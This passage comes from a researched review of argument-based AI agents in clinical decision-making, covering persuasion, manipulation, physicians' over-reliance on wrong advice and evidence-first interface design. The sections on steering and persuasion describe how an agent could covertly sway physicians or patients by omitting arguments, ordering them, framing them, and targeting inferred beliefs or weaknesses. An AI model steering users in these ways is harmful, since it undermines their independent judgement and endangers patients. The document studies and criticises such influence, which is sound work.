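The agent at the top of the table also got the best ratings from its users. Five of the 17 rated its effect very positive and 12 rated it positive. The agent that offered the three closest arguments got 12 positive ratings and 5 neutral ones, while the one that offered the three likeliest got 2 very positive, 10 positive and 5 neutral. Nobody gave any of the nine agents a negative rating. Rosenfeld and Kraus found this encouraging because it meant that even unused suggestions did not bother people. It also means that users' ratings would have given little warning if an agent had been misleading them.

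### Uptake is not yet influence

The 62 per cent may reflect how well the agent predicted its users' choices rather than how strongly it steered them. An agent that predicts well will suggest what people were about to say, so they will seem to follow its advice even when it has not influenced them.

The figures are compatible with no steering. The three closest arguments had an uptake of 47 per cent, but a list of that kind had already matched people's next argument 57 per cent of the time in discussions without an agent. The three likeliest arguments had an uptake of 26 per cent, although the model that predicted them had been right more than 70 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough, because the model learned from chats in which people picked from a fixed list, while the agents' users typed freely. Showing people a prediction may even have put them off using it. Rosenfeld and Kraus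 suspect that predicted arguments seemed trite and left users feeling unoriginal.

The agent that made random suggestions comes closest to a test of influence. It showed three of the 32 to 38 unused arguments at a time, so a new argument that a person was already going to make had an 8 or 9 per cent chance of being on the screen. Uptake was 10 per cent, so the suggestions seem to have had little effect. But 17 short chats are too few to rule out an effect of several percentage points, and a random suggestion about vaccines is much easier to ignore than a well-chosen one.

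Rosenfeld and Kraus had no comparison group without an agent, because they wanted to find out which suggestions people would use and like. To measure steering, the agent could compute its suggestion for every participant but show it to only half of them, chosen at random. The other half would reveal how many people make the same argument unprompted. Here are some invented figures for physicians discussing a treatment:

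| What the agent suggests | Make the argument when they see it (%) | Make it anyway (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument the physician will probably make next | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| An argument that physicians rarely think of | 15 | 2 | 13 |

The agent with four times the uptake has less than half the influence, 5 percentage points compared with 13. Its influence would also be harder to detect. A study would need about 1,500 physicians in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 55 and 60 per cent, but fewer than 100 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 15 per cent.

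The treatment matters more than the argument, so the experiment should also record what the physicians prescribe. It could randomly give some physicians three good arguments for drug X and others three good arguments for the alternative. Suppose 50 per cent of unaided physicians choose X, compared with 57 per cent of those given arguments for X and 43 per cent of those given arguments for the alternative. The choice of suggestions would then move 14 physicians in every 100 from one drug to the other.

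Even this experiment could miss one effect, because an agent that predicts a person's next argument will mostly suggest arguments for what she already thinks. Rosenfeld and Kraus deliberately built this tendency into their model to reflect how people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs. A physician who leans towards X would then see more reasons for X, and a colleague who leans the other way would see more reasons against it. The overall share of prescriptions for X might not change, but fewer physicians would change their minds. The experimenters would therefore have to ask each physician which way she leans at the start. If 20 per cent of the unaided group later changed their minds and only 8 per cent of the group with the agent did, the agent would have had a large effect that the prescription totals did not show.

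### Ways to steer without deciding

An agent that shows a person three arguments out of 40 can steer the choice both by what it shows and by what it leaves out. In the drug example, an agent that suggests the symptoms, the guideline and the price as topics makes a discussion of the contraindication less likely, even if every argument it offers is true. When the arguments come from a fixed list, researchers can look for a pattern in the 37 that were left out. A language model that writes its own arguments has no such list, so an auditor must first work out what it could have mentioned.

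The order of the arguments matters if people give more attention to the first ones they read, or stop once they find a good one. Rosenfeld and Kraus shuffled the options in their questionnaire to avoid such biases. Shuffling is harder to use in a working system, because a physician with two minutes needs to see the most important argument first, so someone has to decide which argument that is.

Timing has a similar effect. The flu agents waited until the participants had made two arguments that the agents could learn from, so the discussion had begun before any suggestions appeared. If an agent opens the discussion, its first argument sets the topic, and the studies of relevance suggest that the replies will stay close to it. A physician whose agent begins with the cost of X may spend the next few minutes on cost.

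Wording can change the apparent strength of an argument without changing its content. For example, a patient's willingness to have an operation may depend on whether it is described as having 90 per cent survival or 10 per cent mortality. Wording can also affect what the system records about the user. In Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh's experiment (*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, 2024), participants discussed a fictional venue for a company event with an AI assistant. They replied by choosing one of five ready-made counterarguments, and the system used the wording of their choice to estimate how certain they were. It assigned a probability of 0.9 to "there is no doubt that" and 0.5 to "it could be the case that". A participant who felt sure of an objection but found it only in a hesitant version would have been recorded as uncertain.

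A menu of replies also limits what a person can object to. The follow-up study, *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025), reduced the choice to three counterarguments. This makes sense in an experiment that needs comparable answers, and choosing a reply is quicker than writing one. But a physician with a menu like this could raise the contraindication only if the designers had thought of it, so whoever writes the menu writes part of both sides of the argument. Because the user can ignore a suggestion but cannot choose a missing reply, this may be the strongest form of steering in the list.

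### An agent that works out what its user believes

Tang and colleagues limited the replies because they wanted to solve the separate problem of how an agent can find out what the other person already believes. An agent explains things better with this information, and the designers of most earlier systems assumed it would be available. Persona, the method in the 2025 paper, infers it from the dialogue.

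Persona starts with a list of views that the person might hold and gives each the same probability. When it makes an argument, the person rates her confidence in it from 0.1 (very low) to 0.9 (very high). Persona then converts this rating into a probability, because people differ in how they use such scales. It relies on an idea from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions on which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. If c is the person's rating, the probability p is:

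- p = ½ + ½ × ((c − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r), if c is above s
- p = ½ − ½ × ((s − c) / s)^(1/r), if c is s or lower

Here, s is the rating this person gives to an even chance, and r determines how far her ratings depart from a straight line. Persona estimates both from her earlier answers. If s is 0.5 and r is 1.5, a rating of 0.6 becomes a probability of about 0.67.

Persona next divides the possible views into those that agree with the argument's premises and those that do not. It distributes probability p among the views that agree, in proportion to their earlier probabilities, and the remaining probability among the others. Persona repeats this update when the person replies with an argument of her own.

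In the drug example, the physician might hold one of four views, depending on whether she believes that X works for this condition and whether she believes that the patient can tolerate it. The agent argues that X works and the patient can tolerate it, so the physician should prescribe it. She rates this argument 0.6, then replies that the patient cannot tolerate X, with a probability of 0.9.

| What the physician may believe | At the start | After the agent's argument | After her reply |
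|---|---|---|---|
| X works, and the patient can tolerate it | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| X works, but the patient cannot tolerate it | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| X does not work, but the patient can tolerate it | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| X does not work, and the patient cannot tolerate it | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The agent now has a good idea of where the disagreement lies, and it can use the same calculation for different aims. If it is meant to help reach a good decision, it can look for a test result that shows whether the patient tolerates X, and skip the trials that show X works. If it is meant to get X prescribed, it can work out which objection to weaken and which subject to avoid.

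Persona's estimates are useful but far from certain. Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people for up to five rounds of discussion with Blitzcrank and used the data from 184 of them. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue by how likely they found them. Persona's rankings matched theirs more closely than the rankings from two older methods. Persona also did better than a version that used the same settings for everyone and a version that did not convert ratings, though not clearly in the fifth round. When tested on how strongly people believed particular arguments, it did no better than the version that did not convert ratings, so personal settings may not be worth the effort for that purpose.

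In the 2024 study, the system's rankings correlated with the participants' at 0.75 or more in 55 per cent of cases. With four items, a correlation that high means the two rankings were identical or differed by one swap between neighbours, which would happen by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The agent therefore had a fairly accurate model of the person in about half of the cases. In the other half, an agent that left out whatever it predicted the person knew could easily have left out the fact they needed. Tang and colleagues explain that the system also could not identify which part of an argument a person doubted, because participants gave one rating to each argument as a whole.

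The 2024 study also found that trust in the agent's arguments increased as the dialogue went on, as Tang and colleagues had hypothesized. Of the 143 participants whose data the researchers kept, 99 stayed for all three rounds, and their average rating rose from 0.51 to 0.55 and then 0.66. But the agent gave new arguments in each round, so trust may have risen because the later ones were better, and no comparison group read the same arguments without a conversation. If the rise came from familiarity, it would be worrying in a clinic, because the arguments a physician hears last would have an advantage whatever their quality.

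Neither study tested whether arguments chosen using the inferred beliefs changed people's minds. Tang and colleagues say they plan to investigate how such models can help generate more persuasive arguments.

### Agents that set out to persuade

The Bar-Ilan researchers had already built an agent, SPA, that argues with a person directly and tries to change his or her mind. Their earlier flu agents aimed for suggestions that users would find satisfying. SPA combines an argument graph and machine learning with Markov optimisation, a planning method that judges each move by where the whole sequence is likely to lead. Such an agent might begin with a weak argument because the likely reply would let it use a strong one. In two field experiments with a total of more than 100 people, SPA persuaded people significantly more often than a simpler agent did, and no worse than people persuaded each other.

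This is a considerable achievement for an agent built on argument graphs, but "no worse" is a cautious result, because an experiment of that size could easily miss a moderate difference. Language models have since gone further. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result matters more for questions of control because it measures what people did, and people can say they agree with an argument without acting on it.

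Applying that ratio to a hospital would be a mistake. A potential donor usually has no evidence about the charity, whereas a physician has examined the patient, may know a fact that settles the matter, and is responsible for the treatment. Most medical systems are designed to inform physicians, which should make them less persuasive than a system designed to get donations, although a model can be persuasive without being designed to be. Finally, a treatment decision can be correct or incorrect, unlike a decision to donate. Counting how often physicians change their prescriptions would therefore measure persuasion without showing whether the changes corrected mistakes or introduced them.

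But a physician may be tired, short of time and working outside her specialty, and she has some reason to expect the system to be right. A patient deciding at home whether to take a tablet resembles the potential donor more than her doctor does, because the patient usually cannot check the medical claims. So the results probably apply more to chatbots that advise patients than to systems that advise specialists, but this is a guess until someone runs the randomised experiment with each group.

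Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's opinion can sway a language model's answers, which adds a way of steering that older agents had only in part. A physician who mentions that she suspects a migraine may get back a list of good arguments for migraine. She could take this as a second opinion, when it is partly her own opinion reworded, and become more confident even though nobody set out to persuade her.

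### Giving reasons and getting round them

Influence alone does not make a suggestion improper, since the best suggestions influence decisions the most. If an agent finds a contraindication in the patient's record and points it out, nearly every physician will change her decision, and nobody would want the agent to withhold it. The usual defence of such influence is that it works through the physician's judgement. She learns something true that bears on the choice, she can check it, and she would have wanted to know it.

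Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in other cases. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. On this view, an agent that puts the manufacturer's preferred drug at the top of a list manipulates the physician if she takes the order to reflect the evidence. Disclosure would then solve much of the problem. But an agent that told a patient it would keep bringing up his fear of needles until he agreed to the tablets would still be putting improper pressure on him. Concealment makes manipulation easier, but it is probably not the only thing that makes manipulation wrong.

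Robert Noggle instead argues that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards that the influencer thinks they should meet. This explains the case of the patient with the needles, whose fear is out of proportion to the danger. It also allows for some appeals to emotion, since a doctor who makes a heavy drinker worry about his liver is trying to bring the patient's worry into line with the facts. A software agent may have no standards of its own, so it makes more sense to look at what its designers rewarded. If they trained it to produce correct diagnoses, its persuasive arguments are at least meant to serve the physician's own purpose, but if they trained it to get its suggestions accepted, it will use any argument that persuades her, including a weak one that flatters her.

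The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein start from the fact that somebody has to design the list. Some argument must come first, so the designer may as well choose the order that helps people by their own standards, provided they remain free to choose otherwise. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfectly neutral display, but it does not justify every order. In a hospital, it is not obvious whose standards count. Putting the cheaper drug first may help the budget but give the patient side effects, while the physician may have no preference. People are also less free to choose otherwise if the alternative is missing from the screen.

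Presenting only the true arguments for one side is harder to judge than appealing to fear or selling the top place in a list. Each argument may be accurate, relevant and easy to check, yet the set can still mislead because it leaves out the other side. Lawyers argue this way in court, which is generally accepted because the other side also has a lawyer and the judge knows that both are partisan. A physician who consults a system alone has nobody to present the other side unless the system does. The same arguments could therefore be fair in a debate between two agents but misleading in a summary she believes is balanced.

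One useful test is whether the agent would have shown the argument if it had supported the opposite choice. A system that reports every drug interaction it finds passes, but one that reports interactions only for drugs its owner would rather not supply fails, even if every report is true. Another test is whether the argument would still persuade the physician if she knew why the agent had chosen it. It would be more persuasive if she learned that the agent raised it because the patient's kidneys are failing, but it would no longer persuade her if she learned that the agent raised it because doctors with her history of answers tend to give in at this point.

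Personal arguments can pass both tests. A patient who wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding has a real reason to prefer the treatment with the shorter recovery, and an agent that takes the wedding into account is responding to what she values. The same information could help an agent frighten her into the treatment with the higher sales target. Her consent to the use of her personal details would not justify both uses, because she might well agree to the first without expecting the second.

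Most accounts of manipulation concern the person who makes the choice, but a physician is choosing for a patient. She might agree to an agent that shows her only arguments for her own first diagnosis, know exactly how it works and enjoy using it. It is hard to say that the agent has manipulated her on the accounts of Susser and colleagues and of Noggle, though the patient would still have good reason to object.

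## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from a system?

The right to overrule a system protects a patient only if the physician uses it when the system is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance in the usual way, as accepting incorrect output or handing a decision to a system that should not make it. For example, a doctor over-relies when she accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Experiments need to measure both, because a physician who rejected all advice would never over-rely but would gain nothing from the system.

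### Measuring reliance

Suppose a physician gives an initial answer to each of 100 cases, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. The advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

| Advice | Her first answer | Cases | Final answer follows the advice | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 6 | 6 |
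| Wrong | Same mistake as the advice | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Three rates describe what she did:

- She accepted wrong advice in 14 of 20 cases, or 70 per cent.
- She rejected right advice in 8 of 80 cases, or 10 per cent.
- She changed her answer after the advice in 18 of 100 cases, or 18 per cent.

Her accuracy rose from 72 to 78 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would call the system a success. The 70 per cent overstates how often the advice misled her, because in eight of those 14 cases she had already made the same mistake alone. The advice misled her in the other six, which is half of the 12 right answers she could have lost. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record her first answer or compare her with physicians who get no advice. The share of changed answers is the least informative measure on its own, because it adds her 12 corrections to her six new mistakes.

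### A trial with planted errors

The most direct test so far is a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

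| Outcome | Error-free advice (%) | Errors in three of six cases (%) | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9 | 73.3 | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5 | 76.1 | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice the average, or around 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

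The control group received correct advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. For example, if physicians working alone would diagnose a case correctly 70 per cent of the time, correct advice might raise this to 90 per cent and wrong advice might lower it to 53. The gap would be 37 percentage points, but wrong advice would have caused only 17 of them. The scores also do not measure how often physicians adopted the planted error. Some may have scored lower because they noticed that something was wrong and lost time working out what it was.

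A hospital would not tolerate a system that was wrong in half of the cases, so the trial could overstate the total harm. It could also understate the chance that a clinician follows any one error, because people who often see a system fail have more reason to check it. A physician whose system is wrong once a month may have stopped checking by the time an error occurs.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians output from the newer ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors. Those who saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Both groups saw the errors, so the trial does not show how much harm the errors did.

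### When the system makes its own mistakes

Other experiments used the systems' own mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see the suggestions only in a randomly selected subset of consultations.

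When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if they could not. So more than two-thirds of the apparent over-reliance may have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant and could be chance, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

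The doctors included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6 per cent of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and 62.3 per cent when they could not. This comparison favours the assistant because the doctors without it could not look anything up. The study is also affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded physicians' first answers, which allows a calculation like the one above. The study tested CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and citations, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.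 They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The cases of disagreement are more informative:

- When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician kept a wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases (36 per cent).
- When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 per cent).

Over-reliance and under-reliance were therefore about equally common when they could affect the outcome. CORA helped overall because it was right much more often than it was wrong. No group reconsidered the question without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from simply looking at it a second time.

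Earlier trials also suggest that physicians leave much of a good model's knowledge unused. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) lists two later trials in which physicians did better with a model than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the model alone. Not all of this is under-reliance, because a physician who asks a model a poor question may never receive a good answer to accept or reject.

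### Physicians who changed the advice

The strongest evidence that physicians can cope with bad advice comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). In sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study's system, a search over similar past patients rather than a language model, recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among those patients.

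The researchers chose complex cases, where the system was weak, and asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat four to six cases each. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians who always followed the single recommended treatment would have chosen a best-rated treatment in 31.8 per cent of decisions. The physicians who saw the recommendation chose a best-rated treatment in 56.3 per cent, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without advice. The improvement over no advice could be chance, but physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did better than they would have by always following it.

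Physicians who saw the system's advice chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions, while unaided physicians would have picked it in 8.0 per cent. This increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, typically accepting the recommended fluids and adjusting the vasopressors. These adjusted plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. One participant spent more time thinking because it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

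A study that records only whether physicians followed the advice would count these adjustments as rejections, and so miss both the system's influence and the physicians' contribution. The physicians might not notice the influence either.

There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals to specialists. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes who had received the chatbot's assessments, and did little better than chance. This suggests that physicians were not copying the assessments wholesale, but a physician can adopt a wrong diagnosis and still write it up in her usual way.

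### Do experience and training protect physicians?

The physicians in the Pakistan trial were still susceptible to planted errors after taking the course. Everyone in the trial took it, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

Experience seems to help somewhat. In a 2023 mammography experiment, which Sánchez also reviews, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system lowered the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80 to 20 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from about 82 to 46 per cent. The study is now mainly of historical interest.

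*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar division with language models. Lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists in blood diseases. Biased output greatly reduced the gains, and asking the model for further analysis did not solve this. This is a problem for hospitals, because the physicians with the most to gain from advice may also be the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

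### Does giving reasons help?

Much of the case for argumentation systems depends on the hope that people can judge advice better when they see the reasons for it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

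| What the radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Followed right diagnosis (%) | Followed wrong diagnosis (%) | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 81–90 | 25–31 | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 13 of 20 for the first on the list | 75–88 | 63–80 | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94 | 30 | +12.2 points |

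The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant compared with no AI.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The figures therefore only partly support the conclusion of Spitzer and colleagues that the reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The higher accuracy of radiologists who saw the reasoning, compared with those who saw almost no explanation, seems to come mostly from following right diagnoses more often and from GPT-4 being right in one more case. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. GPT-4 made only four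 to seven errors per format, and not always on the same cases, so the rates for wrong advice are uncertain.

When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons, radiologists who saw those reasons step by step still followed the diagnosis 94 per cent of the time. This suggests that they were not using the reasoning as a strict test of the diagnosis.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although doctors often draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists may take the five options as complete and not think of a sixth. Sivaraman and colleagues found something similar when they gave some physicians two or three treatments to consider. The share choosing a listed treatment rose from 15.6 to 38.5 per cent, with no significant difference between good and poor lists. Another group saw treatments to avoid. When this advice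 was poor, their use of the listed treatments fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent, even though some of those treatments were good. Both kinds of list had seemed likely to leave physicians more room for their own judgement than a single recommendation.

Citations can also mislead. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician adopted its answer in 77 per cent of cases if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34 per cent if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support, but only 2 of 25 without it.

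So the physicians responded to evidence, as they should, but they could not always tell whether it proved the answer. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without showing that the drug is the best choice. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so wrong answers may have seemed well supported mainly on difficult questions, where physicians were already less sure of themselves.

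Older work gives little reason to expect that explanations will prevent over-reliance. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. *AI Consilium* cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors.

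### Understanding, trust and the form of an explanation

Rago and colleagues studied what makes people feel that they understand an explanation, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). They showed members of the public and medical students two kinds of explanation for estimates from QCancer, which calculates a person's risk of cancer from factors such as age, smoking and symptoms. SHAP, presented as charts, divides the estimate among all the factors according to their average contribution. Occlusion-1, a simpler method presented as either charts or text, removes one factor at a time and shows how much the estimate changes.

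Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers separated content from format, only the text version did better than the SHAP charts, so people seem to have been responding mainly to the text format. This is useful to designers of argumentation systems, since arguments are easy to put into words, but it is also a reason for caution, because readers may trust a bad argument more when it is easy to read.

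Helpfulness ratings do not reveal over-reliance. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, but those who saw the list were at least twice as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

### Loss of skill

A physician who relies on a system for years may get worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

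This was a before-and-after comparison, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could also have lowered the rate. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they had become used to having help. That might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

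| Endoscopists | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the difference disappears once the analysis adjusts for who did the procedures. The experienced group's results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. Most of the endoscopists used AI for only about 100 colonoscopies, which may be too few to change their habits.

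Starting with AI might even be good training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists.

None of these studies tested whether physicians lose the ability to argue about a treatment. Spotting a polyp mostly takes attention and perception, while thinking of a contraindication takes knowledge of the drug and the patient. A physician who always lets an agent raise the contraindications might get out of practice, or she might learn from seeing so many. Which happens probably depends on whether she tries to think of her own objections before reading the agent's.

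### From single recommendations to arguments

The experiments with clinicians tested single recommendations, lists, or advice from a chatbot or assistant. None had physicians and agents attack each other's arguments under fixed rules, so the over-reliance rates from these experiments do not apply directly to argumentation systems.

CORA comes closest to an argumentation system because it connects a claim to the evidence for it. Its users also had to judge whether each passage supported the answer, which is similar to answering a critical question from an argument scheme. Many who wrongly answered yes then gave up a correct diagnosis. Users of an argumentation system could make the same mistake. However, CORA showed only passages for its own answer, whereas an argumentation system could also have shown the strongest objection. Physicians might then have kept some of the 15 correct answers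 they abandoned, but nobody has tested this.

The sepsis results are more encouraging because physicians improved poor advice by keeping one part and changing another. A graph with separate arguments for the fluids and the vasopressors would make this easier to do and to record. It would also let researchers measure over-reliance for each argument, since a physician can be right to accept the advice on fluids but wrong to accept the advice on vasopressors.

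The results for lists suggest a risk in using preferred semantics, which can leave the user to choose between several positions. One sepsis physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and an unresolved tie between two treatments would present the same problem. The physician might search the patient's record for an argument that breaks the tie, or might take whichever treatment comes first on the screen. The median decision in the sepsis study took 106 seconds, which leaves little time to search the record.

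## Which designs help people judge for themselves, and at what cost?

In most experiments with wrong advice, physicians saw the system's answer and then decided whether to accept it. Some designers think this is part of the problem, because a person who starts from that answer may look mainly for reasons to keep it. They have tried showing evidence without an answer, asking for the person's own judgement first, having the system discuss points of disagreement, and assigning an agent to argue the opposite case.

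### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then explains why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision support works like Bluster, and proposes "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence. The system may filter out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the rest to examine and sees the evidence for and against them.

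Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system narrows these to three, and the doctor picks one, basal cell carcinoma. The screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can also see both lists for melanoma. A system that recommended basal cell carcinoma and gave reasons for the recommendation would typically leave out the evidence against it.

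The design follows research on how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

The system also needs a way to tell which observations support a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is:

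weight of evidence = log (probability of x if h is true / probability of x if h is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 20 per cent of other lesions do. Bleeding then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If 10 per cent of the carcinomas itch and 40 per cent of the other lesions do, itching has a weight of about −1.4. Together they count slightly against the diagnosis, provided bleeding and itching are independent.

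Le and colleagues add a factor for the importance of each observation, so a clinician who knows that dense hair in the photograph is irrelevant can in effect set its weight to zero. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web tool that shows this kind of evidence for and against skin-cancer diagnoses.

Vasileiou and colleagues describe their argument-based agents as similar in spirit to evaluative AI. But their solver also computes a conclusion, so a physician's experience will depend on whether she sees that conclusion before she considers the arguments.

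### One prescription, two interfaces

Suppose a physician has to choose between drug X and an alternative. The patient's record contains an old note about a reaction to a drug related to X. The system has read the note and still ranks X first.

| Step | Recommend-first interface | Evidence-first interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system compares the drugs and selects X | The system removes unsuitable drugs and keeps X and the alternative |
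| 2 | The screen recommends X and gives reasons for it | The physician chooses which drug to examine, and starts with X |
| 3 | The physician decides whether to accept X | The screen lists the evidence for X and, against it, the old reaction |
| 4 | If she rejects X, she looks for another drug | She judges how much the reaction matters, then examines the alternative |
| 5 | She prescribes | She compares the two drugs and prescribes |

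With the recommend-first interface, the physician starts using her judgement at step 3, after the system has weighed the old reaction, and she may not learn that there was a reaction to weigh. With the evidence-first interface, she starts at step 2 and weighs the reaction herself at step 4. She might remember that the patient nearly died of it, or that it was a mild rash with another cause.

The evidence-first interface still gives the system a good deal of influence. If the system removes the alternative at step 1 or leaves the old reaction off the list at step 3, she has to notice the gap herself. She also has to read two lists instead of the single recommendation the other interface gave her.

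### Does showing the evidence improve decisions?

Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The researchers chose the houses so that a model's predictions were wrong for half of them.

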